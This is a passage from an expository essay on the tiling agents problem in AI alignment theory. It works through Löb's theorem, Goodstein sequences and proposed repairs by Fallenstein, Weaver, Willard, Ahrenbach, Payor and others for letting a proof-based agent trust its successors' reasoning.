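| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers keep growing for a very long time, but this sequence also reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) sets out the argument, which depends on the last column, where ω is the first ordinal after all the finite numbers. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, because ω has already replaced the base, but subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. The ordinals therefore decrease at every step, even while the numbers rise. A decreasing sequence of ordinals can't go on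 forever, so the sequence of numbers must reach 0.

For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence ends by calculating it to the end. But PA cannot prove that all the sequences end. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed this in 1982, and Rathjen gives a more elementary proof. All the ordinals in these sequences lie below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. If PA could prove that all the sequences end, it could also prove that no sequence of a certain computable kind descends forever below ε₀. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that this second claim implies the consistency of PA, so PA could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

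The draft also claims that PA+1 proves the general statement, and this is correct, though the draft describes it as unchecked. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (Freund, 2020) cites a theorem of Kreisel and Lévy that adding uniform reflection to PA is equivalent to adding induction up to ε₀, which is enough for Goodstein's argument. A more direct argument shows what trust contributes. The starting number n determines an ordinal below ε₀, and PA proves induction up to each specific ordinal below ε₀. PA can also prove this fact about itself, so it proves "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n ends". PA cannot conclude from this that every sequence ends, but PA+1 can, by uniform reflection.

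A weaker principle than the full schema is enough. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) considers a wider class of Goodstein sequences, whose base may grow by any primitive recursive rule. Over PA, the claim that all these sequences end is equivalent to 1-consistency. This amounts to the soundness of PA for statements of the form "some number has property P", where P is again something a calculation can check.

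The schema needs its variable, however, because the version without it can't prove the general claim about Goodstein sequences. For each sentence ψ, if PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → ψ. If it doesn't, □ψ → ψ follows from the true statement that no number codes a proof of ψ. Freund explains that adding true statements of this kind never lets a theory prove that a program computes some new function for every input. Adding the Goodstein claim would let PA prove this about a new function, because the claim implies that the program that counts the steps to 0 always finishes, and that count grows too fast for PA to prove this on its own.

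The loss could affect an agent that is deciding whether to build a museum exhibit. A visitor enters a number, and a machine runs the Goodstein sequence from that number and unlocks the exit when the sequence reaches 0. A parent that uses PA+1 can prove that the exit will always unlock. Its successor, which uses PA, can prove this for any particular number, but it has no single proof that covers every number a visitor might enter. If the criterion of action requires such a proof, only the parent can build the exhibit.

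In practice, a visitor who entered 4 would never get out, and an engineer would care much more about that than about the proof. Freund notes that rather weak theories suffice for much of contemporary mathematics. The agent does lose theorems, but it might go down many levels before it missed one in its ordinary work. It would notice much sooner that it had reached T and could no longer approve a successor.

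### Four requirements for a solution

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set four requirements for a solution. The first is indefinitely tiling trust, meaning that an agent should be able to approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms, which can approve another, and so on without limit. The T+n agents fail this requirement because building each successor uses up a level.

The second, reflectively coherent quantified belief, concerns general statements. If an agent proves that for every n it can prove φ(n), it should also be able to prove that φ(n) holds for every n. PA does not satisfy this condition either, as Goodstein sequences show.

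Weaver showed that no better choice of axioms will satisfy this requirement as it stands. Let S be any consistent theory that includes PA and whose axioms a machine can recognise, and let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof in S of 0 = 1". The following argument can be formalised in S. For any n, if n does not code such a proof, a calculation confirms this, so S proves φ(n). If n does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). S therefore proves that, for every n, S proves φ(n). If S met the requirement, it would also prove that no n codes a proof of 0 = 1, which means proving its own consistency.

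Weaver discussed a related problem in 2005, when writing about the limits of predicative mathematics, which avoids certain circular definitions. Logicians had described an idealised reasoner who could accept each theory in a series but never the whole series. Weaver found it implausible that a rational agent who could see the pattern would be limited in this way. He later proved that a fixed formal theory does have this limitation, whether or not a rational agent does. He still considers it reasonable for an agent to act on a proof that every φ(n) is provable, even if the agent can't turn this into a proof that every φ(n) is true.

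The other two requirements correspond to the two cases in which Weaver's machine M knew that a proof existed but couldn't act on that knowledge. Naturalistic trust would let M act on its assistant's report of a proof, and reflective trust would let M act on its own short proof that a longer proof exists.

Weaver sees a simple remedy for these two cases, which is to change the agent's rule so that a proof of □φ permits whatever a proof of φ permits. But he adds a case, suggested by Cameron Freer, in which this remedy fails. Suppose an agent proves "φ or □φ" but can't prove either half. If φ holds, the agent may act, and if φ is provable, the new rule also lets it act, so acting should be safe either way. But the agent can't act even under the new rule, because it has proved neither φ nor □φ.

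## Changing the axioms or the logic so that trust can continue

A chain that starts at T+3 stops because the level drops at each step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft considers theories whose labels increase instead, so that every theory proves the next one sound and no theory is the last. To keep the formulas short, let the base theory be PA.

### A sequence with no last theory

Let N₀, N₁, N₂ and so on be theories, each of which adds to PA the soundness schema for the next one:

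Nₙ = PA + "∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x))" for every formula φ, where □ means "Nₙ₊₁ proves".

A parent that uses N₀ could approve a successor that uses N₁, which could approve one that uses N₂, and so on. No agent would have to trust its own theory, so Löb's theorem doesn't directly rule out the arrangement.

Exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, even though the definition looks circular because the axioms of N₀ mention N₁, whose axioms mention N₂, and so on. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a proof of this, mostly by Will Sawin. A program that lists the axioms of Nₙ can refer to its own code, much as the sentence L referred to itself in the proof of Löb's theorem.

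Unfortunately, these theories are all inconsistent. Let E be the statement "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent".

1. Every Nₙ proves that Nₙ₊₁ is consistent, since this is one instance of the soundness schema. So every Nₙ proves E.
2. Every Nₙ therefore proves whatever PA + E proves. PA can establish this for all n at once, because all the theories have the same definition.
3. Now reason in PA + E. By E, some Nₘ is consistent. By line 2, Nₘ proves whatever PA + E proves, so PA + E must be consistent too.
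4. This means that PA + E proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it is inconsistent.
5. Every Nₙ proves whatever PA + E proves, so every Nₙ is inconsistent.

A parent that used N₀ could prove that any action at all was safe, including writing 3 and 5 in the registers.

The argument requires very little trust, since it would work just as well if each theory proved only that the next was consistent. But line 2 requires PA to prove something about the whole infinite sequence, and the draft's repair prevents PA from proving it.

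### Trust with a condition attached

Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". The repaired theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on have this condition in front of the soundness schema:

Tₙ = PA + "ψ(n) → ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x))" for every formula φ, where □ means "Tₙ₊₁ proves".

For any particular n, a calculation settles whether ψ(n) holds. In the coding used earlier, 90 codes the statement 0 = 0, which is not a contradiction, so PA proves ψ(90), and T₉₀ proves that T₉₁ is sound. If ZF is consistent, PA proves ψ(n) for every other n too, so every theory in the sequence proves the next one sound. But "ψ(n) holds for every n" is the statement that ZF is consistent, which PA can't prove, so PA can't carry out line 2 for all the theories at once.

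This blocks one proof of inconsistency, but there might be others. The draft therefore proves that T₀ is consistent if ZF is. The proof uses a theory R, which adds to PA a truth predicate for sentences in the language of PA. Tarski's theorem allows this because the predicate doesn't apply to sentences that contain it.

1. Reason in R, and suppose that T₀ proves a contradiction. Go through the proof to its first false line. The axioms of PA are true, and the rules of logic never lead from truths to a falsehood, so this line must be one of the axioms that T₀ adds to PA.
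2. The added axiom can be false only if ψ(0) is true and T₁ proves something false.
3. By the same reasoning, the proof in T₁ contains a false axiom, so ψ(1) is true and T₂ proves something false. Continuing in this way, ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent.
4. R therefore proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
5. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. R can check the proof of the contradiction, so R proves that ZF is consistent. But ZF can prove every arithmetical statement that R proves, so ZF proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF is then inconsistent.

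If ZF is consistent, then so is T₀. The later theories are then consistent too, because T₀ proves everything they prove. For example, if T₁ proves φ, then PA proves that T₁ proves φ. Since T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound, T₀ proves φ.

An agent can now have an endless line of successors that can all prove PA is sound, because each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound and Tₙ₊₁ contains PA. Each step still loses some theorems, as in the descent from T+3, but even the billionth agent can prove that all Goodstein sequences end, so it can approve the museum exhibit.

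### A false theorem about ZF

The drawback of this repair is that every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof uses Löb's theorem again. Let A be the statement "every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent".

1. Suppose that PA proves A. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent.
2. Reason in Tₙ, and suppose that ZF is consistent. Then ψ(n) holds, so whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Since Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent, ZF is inconsistent, which contradicts the supposition.
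3. So Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The reasoning is the same for every n, so A holds.

PA can carry out these three steps, so it proves "if A is provable, then A". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A.

If ZF is inconsistent, ψ(n) fails for some n, and for that n, Tₙ gives no grounds for trusting the next theory. An agent that uses T₀ therefore concludes that its line of successors will reach an agent that can't justify building another. It can't identify that agent, because it can prove ψ(n) for each particular n. If ZF is consistent, there is no such agent and the line can go on forever. Like the theory W from the first section, T₀ is consistent but has only nonstandard models.

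This false belief can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the museum changes its exhibit so that the exit unlocks when a machine finds a contradiction in ZF. T₀ proves that the machine will eventually find one, so an agent whose goal is for visitors to get out eventually could approve the exhibit, even though the visitors would be stuck.

A better choice of ψ wouldn't solve the problem. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. An endless line of agents that each fully trust the next one's mathematics therefore can't use theories that are true of the ordinary numbers.

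### A sound sequence for goals of a limited kind

The theorem leaves open whether each theory could prove something weaker about the next. At a workshop in December 2013, Christiano and Fallenstein found a sequence that does this. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines it as follows:

Cₙ = PA + "ψ(n) → Cₙ₊₁ is consistent".

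Here ψ(n) concerns ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. Each Cₙ can prove ψ(n) by calculation, so it proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The proof that these theories are consistent starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent and that the smallest number coding a contradiction is 3. Then PA can prove that ψ(3) is false, so the extra axiom of C₃ adds nothing and C₃ is equivalent to PA. C₂ is then equivalent to PA plus the statement that PA is consistent. Similarly, C₁ adds to PA the consistency of C₂, and C₀ adds the consistency of C₁. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent, and the same argument works for any smallest number. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then C₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if C₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If C₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it was, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible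 unless ZFC is inconsistent. So C₀ is consistent if ZFC is. If any later theory were inconsistent, the theory just before it would prove both that it was inconsistent and that it was consistent, so the inconsistency would pass back to C₀.

Because the theories are consistent, they are also sound. Cₙ adds only one axiom to PA, that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent if ψ(n) holds, and this axiom is true. The agent no longer has to believe that ZF or ZFC is inconsistent.

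If the parent can prove that the successor's theory is consistent, it can trust that theory's proofs of statements of the form "every number has property P", where a calculation can check P. If such a statement is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can prove by calculation that it is. If the successor's theory also proved the statement, it would contain a contradiction. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as a goal that qualifies if the world is computable, because for each time t a calculation can show whether the world still exists. "Find a cure by the year 2100" also qualifies, but "eventually find a cure" doesn't, because no finite calculation can show that it's false.

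Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to expected utility. Their agent compares a new action with a default action, each of which leads to an infinite series of future utilities between 0 and 1. They multiply the utilities by weights that shrink over time, such as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. After three steps, these weights add up to ⅞, so later utilities can add at most ⅛. They can therefore express "the new action is at least as good as the default" as a statement about finite stretches of time. For every T and T′, the new action's total up to T, plus the weight remaining after T, must be at least the default's total up to T′.

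Suppose the new action yields 0.4 at each step and the default yields 0.5. After three steps, the new action's total is 0.35, and the remaining ⅛ of the weight could raise it to at most 0.475. The default's total after five steps is already about 0.484, so a short calculation refutes the claim that the new action is at least as good. A similar calculation refutes any false claim of this kind, provided that the utilities and weights are rational numbers that a program can compute. The agent can therefore trust a successor's proofs about these totals and justify rewriting itself indefinitely.

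The agents in this sequence also lose theorems at each step, but the loss is limited in terms of the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength (ε₀ for PA). This ordinal can't rise from one theory to the next, and since ordinals can't fall forever, it must eventually stay the same. Fallenstein conjectured that it is the same for all the theories, but hadn't had time to check.

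A sequence of sound theories cannot go on forever if each must prove much more than the consistency of the next. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the result that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories that each prove the next one 2-consistent. By the usual definition, a theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "some number x is such that P(x, y) holds for every y", where a calculation can check P(x, y) for any given x and y. A line of machines would need a program to determine each machine's axioms, so it could pass on trust in the next theory's consistency forever, but not trust in its 2-consistency.

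### An unspecified number of steps

The draft's other construction, which it calls parametric polymorphism and credits to Fallenstein, lets the parent and successor use exactly the same axioms. It adds to the language of PA a symbol κ, which stands for some number but whose value no axiom specifies. The resulting theory, T_κ, has these additional axioms:

κ > 0 → ∀x (□φ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ − 1)), for every formula φ, where □ means "T_κ proves".

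If T_κ proves a statement about κ, and κ isn't 0, then the same statement holds for κ − 1. Subtracting 1 keeps the theory from proving its own soundness.

The axioms are true whatever ordinary number κ is, and this can be shown one number at a time:

- If κ = 0, the axioms are true because their condition, κ > 0, fails.
- If κ = 1, suppose that T_κ proves φ(κ). The axioms are true when κ = 0, so everything they imply is also true when κ = 0. In particular, φ(0) is true. Since κ − 1 is 0, this is what the axiom requires.
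- If κ = 2, the argument is the same, except that it relies on the axioms being true when κ = 1.

By induction, the axioms are true whichever ordinary number κ stands for. T_κ is therefore consistent, and any theorem that doesn't mention κ is true. Unlike T₀, T_κ doesn't prove that ZF is inconsistent unless it really is.

Agents that use T_κ have to change their criterion of action. An agent that acts at time t must prove that its action is safe up to time t + κ, meaning that the condition "∅ or G" holds up to then. Suppose the parent acts at time 10 by building a successor that will act at time 11, and that κ is 5, although the agents don't know this. The parent has to show that building the successor is safe up to time 15. The successor will act only if it proves that its action is safe up to time 11 + κ, which is 16. When the parent relies on this proof, it has to replace κ with κ − 1,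 so it can conclude only that the action is safe up to time 15, which is all it needs.

The general argument has two cases. If κ > 0, the parent can turn the successor's guarantee up to 11 + κ into a guarantee up to 11 + (κ − 1), which is the same as 10 + κ. If κ = 0, the parent only needs to show safety up to time 10, which it can do directly because the successor hasn't acted yet. If the successor never acts, the world stays in the null outcome. The successor can use the same argument to build a third agent that acts at time 12, and the chain can continue indefinitely because no agent's axioms change.

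The agents' designers know that the theorems of T_κ are true for every value of κ, so if an agent proves that its action is safe up to time 10 + κ, they can conclude that the action is safe forever. The agent can't always draw this conclusion itself, because a general rule for inferring "φ(n) for every n" from "T_κ proves φ(κ)" would imply the soundness schema for statements that don't mention κ, which Löb's theorem rules out.

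It's hard to say what the agent should believe about κ. The symbol doesn't refer to anything in the world, so the agent can't measure it. It can't add a value as an axiom either. If the theory that both agents used had κ = 5 as an axiom, it would prove κ = 5, and the rule about κ − 1 would then imply κ − 1 = 5. Even the axiom κ > 0 would make such a theory inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, because the condition would always hold and the theory would prove its own consistency (by taking φ to be 0 = 1).

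The agent must therefore treat κ = 0 as possible, in which case its criterion protects it only up to the present moment. If κ is 5, a disaster six steps later doesn't count against an action. The agent can't exploit this, because it would have to prove that κ is less than 6. But an assurance that a plan will remain safe for κ steps gives little confidence when nothing else can be said about κ. The construction proves that agents with the same axioms can approve one another without false theorems, but κ has no sensible interpretation as something an agent cares about.

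### Arithmetic that proves its own consistency

All of these repairs keep PA. The computer scientist Dan Willard instead weakened arithmetic until Gödel's second theorem no longer applied. His theories replace addition and multiplication with seven other operations, such as subtraction and division, that never produce a number larger than their inputs. The theories can still express facts about addition, for example by writing 2 + 2 = 4 as 4 − 2 = 2, but they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

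Willard then adds an axiom that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, but Willard proved that his weaker theories can remain consistent. Löb's theorem needs the step from □φ to □□φ. The proof that φ is provable is longer than the proof of φ, so its code number is much larger. PA can prove that the larger number exists, but a theory that can't prove that products always exist may be unable to.

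Willard showed that these theories can include translations of all the theorems of PA that have the form "every number has property P", with P suitably simple. But the versions that can prove that any two numbers have a sum can establish consistency only for a style of proof called semantic tableaux, in which a proof can't establish a lemma and then use it. Rewriting an ordinary proof in this style can make it enormously longer.

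A parent needs more than consistency, and in Willard's theories it can't easily derive the rest from consistency. In Fallenstein's sequence, that step relied on the fact that any counterexample to a false general statement leads to a proof that the statement is false. The code of that proof is larger than the counterexample, so a theory like Willard's may again be unable to prove that the code exists.

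The weakness would also make ordinary engineering harder. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. Willard's theories can't prove that 2ⁿ exists for every n, so an agent that used one couldn't assume that there is a number of possible states for every size of memory. That is a serious handicap for an agent that wants to build successors with more memory than its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem also assumes at least PA, so Willard's result avoids the obstacle by changing the problem.

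### Assertibility instead of truth

Weaver keeps PA but gives the agent another reason for acting. He introduces a predicate for assertibility, which applies to a statement if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Write J(φ) for "φ is assertible". Weaver's axioms include these:

- φ → J(φ). If φ holds, then it is assertible.
- J(φ → ψ) → (J(φ) → J(ψ)). If an implication and its first half are assertible, so is its second half.
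- J(∀n φ(n)) ↔ ∀n J(φ(n)). A general statement is assertible exactly when all its instances are.

Weaver can adopt the first axiom because he uses intuitionistic logic, in which to claim φ is to claim a proof of it, and anyone with a proof of φ can recognise it as one. Without this reading, the axiom would seem too strong, since there might be truths that nobody can justify. He leaves out J(φ) → φ because accepting it would mean affirming every justification at once, including those that use the axiom itself.

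That axiom would make the logic inconsistent. Let L now be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then it is assertible by the first axiom, but by definition it is also not assertible. So L is false. If J(L) → L were an axiom, it would follow that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so L would be true as well. Without the axiom, the argument shows only that L is false. The usual principle that every statement is either true or false would imply that a contradiction is assertible, so Weaver doesn't assume it for statements that contain J.

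He starts with a theory S that extends PA in the language of arithmetic, then adds J, the axioms for J, and a further axiom stating that all of these axioms are assertible. The resulting theory, S_J, proves that all its theorems are assertible. The proof is by induction on the lines of a derivation. The axioms are assertible, and if the earlier lines are assertible, so is anything that follows from them. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because S_J proves only that its theorems are assertible, not that they are true.

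This helps an agent only if the agent can act on J(φ). Under Weaver's "box rule", if φ permits an action, J(φ) permits it too. This solves the problem of the machine M and its assistant. When the assistant reports that a sentence has a proof, M can conclude that the sentence is assertible, and may therefore act. The same reasoning applies when M has a short proof that a much longer proof exists. If M has proved that, for every n, φ(n) is provable, then every φ(n) is assertible, so the statement "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible and M may act on it. In Freer's example, the agent has proved "φ or □φ" but neither half. Each half implies J(φ), so the agent may act.

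The rule is not too permissive. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", which is Gödel's second theorem. If an agent could delete the references to proof, it would get "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Weaver's axioms don't allow this, because "if A is assertible, then B is assertible" doesn't make "if A, then B" assertible.

Weaver also proves that if S is sound and φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, S_J never proves φ, J(φ), J(J(φ)) or any longer statement of this kind. S has to be sound, not just consistent. If S is the theory W, which proves the false statement that PA proves 0 = 1, then S_J proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. An agent with the box rule could then act on a contradiction. The agent's builders still have to know, from outside the theory, that S is sound.

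Delegation is harder than accepting a particular report, because the parent has to approve any action the successor might later justify and take on its own. One solution is to let the successor prove theorems but not act, which makes it an assistant. If the successor must be able to act, Weaver adds an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each one more than the next. The parent must prove that its action makes the goal G assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that J occurs κ₁ times in front of G. The successor must prove the same about its own action, with κ₂ in place of κ₁. When the parent reasons about the successor's proof, it can conclude only that the result is assertible, which adds one more J. This brings the total to κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, the number the parent needs.

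For a chain of ten agents, the constants could be 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 91. Ordinary numbers can't decrease forever, so an infinite chain needs at least some nonstandard constants. Any particular proof uses only finitely many of the constants, which is why the axioms remain consistent. Weaver thought that a nonstandard element was probably unavoidable unless the problem changed in some basic way. He also assumed without proof that his two theorems carry over to the theory with these constants. His solution is therefore more complete for an agent that relies on somebody else's proofs than for one that builds an independent successor.

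### Knowledge without introspection

Ahrenbach's two logics drop a different assumption, the principle □φ → □□φ, which is used in the proof of Löb's theorem. In logics of knowledge, this principle is called positive introspection and means that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. In both of his logics, the agent knows only truths, believes everything it knows, and never believes a contradiction. One logic adds that if the agent believes φ, it does not believe that it doesn't know φ. The other adds a weaker condition, that if the agent believes φ, it does not know that it doesn't know φ.

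A simple example shows that Löb's theorem doesn't follow for belief. Suppose the agent considers only one situation possible, and in that situation p is false and the agent doesn't believe p. The agent then believes "if I believe p, then p is true", because the first half is false in that situation. Löb's theorem would then require the agent to believe p, but it doesn't, because p is false in that situation.

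The logics are hard to apply to a proof-based agent because they are meant for agents that, like humans, are sometimes unsure whether they know something. If □ means provability in PA, positive introspection is a theorem about PA, so a designer can't remove it by choosing a different logic. To drop it, the designer would have to give up standard provability as the agent's reason for acting, and Ahrenbach doesn't say what the agent should check instead.

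A more serious problem goes back to the logician Richard Montague. Consider the sentence "the agent doesn't know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know it. That is what the sentence states, so we have proved it. But Ahrenbach's logics include the usual rule that an agent knows everything provable in the logic, so the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. The contradiction doesn't depend on positive introspection, only on this rule, the principle that knowledge is true, and a self-referring sentence of the kind that Ahrenbach insists a realistic agent can consider. His logics block the derivation of Löb's theorem, but they would have to give up something else to include such sentences without contradiction.

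Ahrenbach also mentions the option of keeping positive introspection and giving up the general principle that knowledge is true. The agent could then confirm that particular things it knows are true, but not that its knowledge is true in general. This option is consistent, and a parent that reasons from PA is in the same position.

### The repairs compared

The table compares the repairs with the four requirements from the previous section. Weaver proved that no consistent theory containing PA can fully satisfy the requirement about general statements. This result applies to all the repairs that keep PA, so the entries in that column describe partial solutions. "Next theory" means the one that follows in the sequence.

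| Repair | Indefinitely tiling trust | General statements | Trust in an assistant's proofs | Trust in one's own unseen proofs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional trust (T₀, T₁, …) | Yes, with slightly different axioms each time | For proofs in the next theory | If the assistant uses the next theory | For proofs in the next theory | Proves that ZF is inconsistent |
| Fallenstein's sound sequence (C₀, C₁, …) | Yes, for goals that a calculation could refute | As above, for checkable properties | As above, for the same kind of statement | As above, for the same kind of statement | Excludes goals with no deadline, such as "eventually find a cure" |
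| Parametric polymorphism (T_κ) | Yes, with the same axioms | If κ > 0 | If κ > 0 | If κ > 0 | κ has no clear meaning for the agent |
| Willard's arithmetic | Not shown | Not shown | Consistency only | Consistency only | Can't prove that products always exist |
| Weaver's assertibility | Only with nonstandard constants | Yes, as permission to act | Yes, as permission to act | Yes, as permission to act | The agent can't infer that an assertible statement is true |
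| Ahrenbach's logics | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Inconsistent if they include certain self-referring sentences |

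## Changing the rule for acting instead of the axioms

The repairs so far give the agents different axioms or a different logic. Another option is to leave T as it is and change what an agent must prove before it acts. The parent can already show that whatever its successor does will come with a proof of safety. The only step it cannot make is from "provably safe" to "safe", and a rule that required only "provably safe" would make that step unnecessary.

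### Two criteria that fail

Safe(a) is the statement that action a leads to ∅ or G. Under the original rule, an agent may take action a only if T ⊢ Safe(a). Weaver's looser rule for the machine M would also allow a if T ⊢ □Safe(a). But if the successor follows the looser rule, the most the parent can show about the successor's action b is □□Safe(b). The parent's rule would then have to accept proofs of statements with two boxes, and the rule of whoever builds the parent would have to accept three.

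Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft therefore considers a rule that accepts any depth. The agent may take action a if, for some number n, T proves □ⁿSafe(a), where □ⁿ means n boxes in a row. The parent can now prove that for each action its successor takes, some n works. But to act, the parent needs a particular n, because it has to write out the statement it proves. Its proof doesn't give one, and the n that works may differ from one action to the next and has no upper limit.

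T can't replace "some n" with a fixed number such as 5. If it could do this for every statement φ, it would prove □⁶φ → □⁵φ. Löb's theorem, applied to □⁵φ, would then give T ⊢ □⁵φ for every φ, including 0 = 1, but □⁵(0 = 1) is false if T is sound.

If T is sound, the looser rule also permits no action that the original rule forbids. When T proves □φ, □φ is true because T is sound, which means that T proves φ. The same argument removes each additional box. Extra boxes might still save an agent a long search.

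The draft's other attempt avoids the number by making the criterion refer to itself. In simplified form, call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable:

K(a) ↔ (Safe(a) ∨ □K(a)).

The agent acts when T ⊢ K(a). For any action a, □K(a) → K(a) follows from the definition. This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so T proves K(a) for every a, and the agent may write 3 and 5 in the registers. Every action really is acceptable in this sense, so T has proved nothing false, but the criterion excludes no action.

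### A separate test for internal changes

The draft also has a rule that does avoid the obstacle, by splitting the criterion in two. Before acting on the outside world, the agent must still prove that the action leads to ∅ or G. Before changing its own program, it only has to prove that the new version will follow the same split rule, acting on the world only when T proves the action safe and changing itself only when T proves that the change passes this test.

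The agent can prove this by reading the new version's code. It never has to prove that the new version's proofs are right, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The chain of versions can therefore continue forever with the same axioms. Anyone who believes T is sound can conclude that everything these versions deliberately do to the world is safe.

This approach gives up the naturalistic principle, since the agent no longer judges a change to itself as it judges other actions. The agent has to know the boundary between itself and the world, and it still can't approve a successor that it builds outside that boundary. The test for internal changes also covers only the actions the new version chooses. If the new version's calculations used so much electricity that a nearby hospital lost power, the change would still pass, as long as the new version never moved its motors without a proof.

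An agent can be blocked from acting even if it never changes its program. Suppose the two registers are behind a lock, and opening the lock is an action in the outside world. Opening it leaves both numbers at 0 but lets the agent write in the registers afterwards. To prove that opening the lock leads to ∅ or G, the agent has to prove that whatever it writes later will be right. It knows only that it will have a proof for whatever it writes. So although the agent may replace its whole program, it may not open the lock unless it has already worked out what it will write.

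### The chocolate problem

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), a LessWrong post by cousin_it, reduces the problem to two questions. Somebody either offers a program X some chocolate or shows it the source code of a program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it takes the chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on.

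X can win by refusing all successors or by accepting only exact copies of itself, but neither rule allows any improvement. If X accepts the programs that PA proves to be winners, it wins but can't accept itself. The post's first attempt at a more general program accepts itself and all provable winners, but it fails in the same way as K because, by Löb's theorem, it also accepts all the losers.

The post's next rule compares Y with X. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses the chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps then neither can Y. X accepts itself, because the statement is trivial when Y is X. If PA is sound, X also wins. X takes the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. Nothing it accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps, and the same argument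 works for every n.

The same post describes another rule, proposed by a correspondent named Wei. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and that Y accepts only programs that X would accept. X again accepts itself. If PA is sound, every later program in the chain is one that X would have accepted directly, so all of them take the chocolate. But the set of acceptable programs can never grow along the chain. X would have to reject a successor that reasons from PA+1, because that successor can recognise more programs as winners than X can.

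### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, uses the chocolate problem to test a different idea. He credits it to a proposal made 13 years earlier by someone called Giles. The parent proves that whenever a program in the chain accepts a successor, there will be a proof that the successor is good, instead of trying to prove that every later program is safe.

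Payor starts with the obvious definition, under which a program is good if every program in every chain of accepted successors starting with it takes the chocolate. One candidate program takes the chocolate and accepts Y when T proves that Y is good. To accept itself, it would need T to prove "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good" for every Y. When Y refuses the chocolate, this amounts to T proving its own consistency.

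He then changes the definition so that the proof becomes part of what "good" means:

good*(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y, if X accepts Y, then □good*(Y).

Let N be a program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T ⊢ good*(Y). The proof that N accepts itself is short:

1. N takes the chocolate. This comes from its code.
2. For every Y, if N accepts Y, then □good*(Y). This also comes from its code, since N accepts nothing else.
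3. good*(N). Lines 1 and 2 together are the definition.
4. □good*(N). T has just proved line 3, so a proof exists, and N accepts itself.

Like K, the definition refers to itself, but it doesn't make every program good. K needed only one of its two conditions, and a proof of K(a) satisfied the second. Here both conditions must hold, and a proof that X is good* doesn't make X take the chocolate. T can refute good*(X) for any program that visibly refuses the chocolate.

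By Löb's theorem, all properties that satisfy the self-referring definition of good* are equivalent. One reader of Payor's post had objected that they might differ, so that N would trust exact copies of itself but not programs that used another version of good*. The reader soon withdrew the objection after seeing that the versions are equivalent. Suppose T proves that two versions agree about every program. Then T proves that a program is good* in one sense exactly when T proves that the program is good* in the other. The definitions differ in nothing else, so the two versions agree. Hence "if it is provable that they agree, they agree" is a theorem, and by Löb's theorem they agree.

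N also accepts the program that used the original definition, along with every program that T can prove good in the original sense. Payor's argument for this also uses Löb's theorem. It requires that T can confirm every acceptance that occurs. T can do this when programs accept a successor after finding a proof, but may be unable to when a program accepts a successor because some statement has no proof.

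An outside observer can conclude that the chain is safe, but only by assuming that T is sound. N takes the chocolate. If N accepts Y, then T proves good*(Y), so by soundness Y is good* and takes the chocolate too. The same step applies to whatever Y accepts. An observer who reasons from T+1 has this assumption as an axiom, and that one extra level is enough for chains of any length, whereas the agents that started from T+3 used up a level with each successor.

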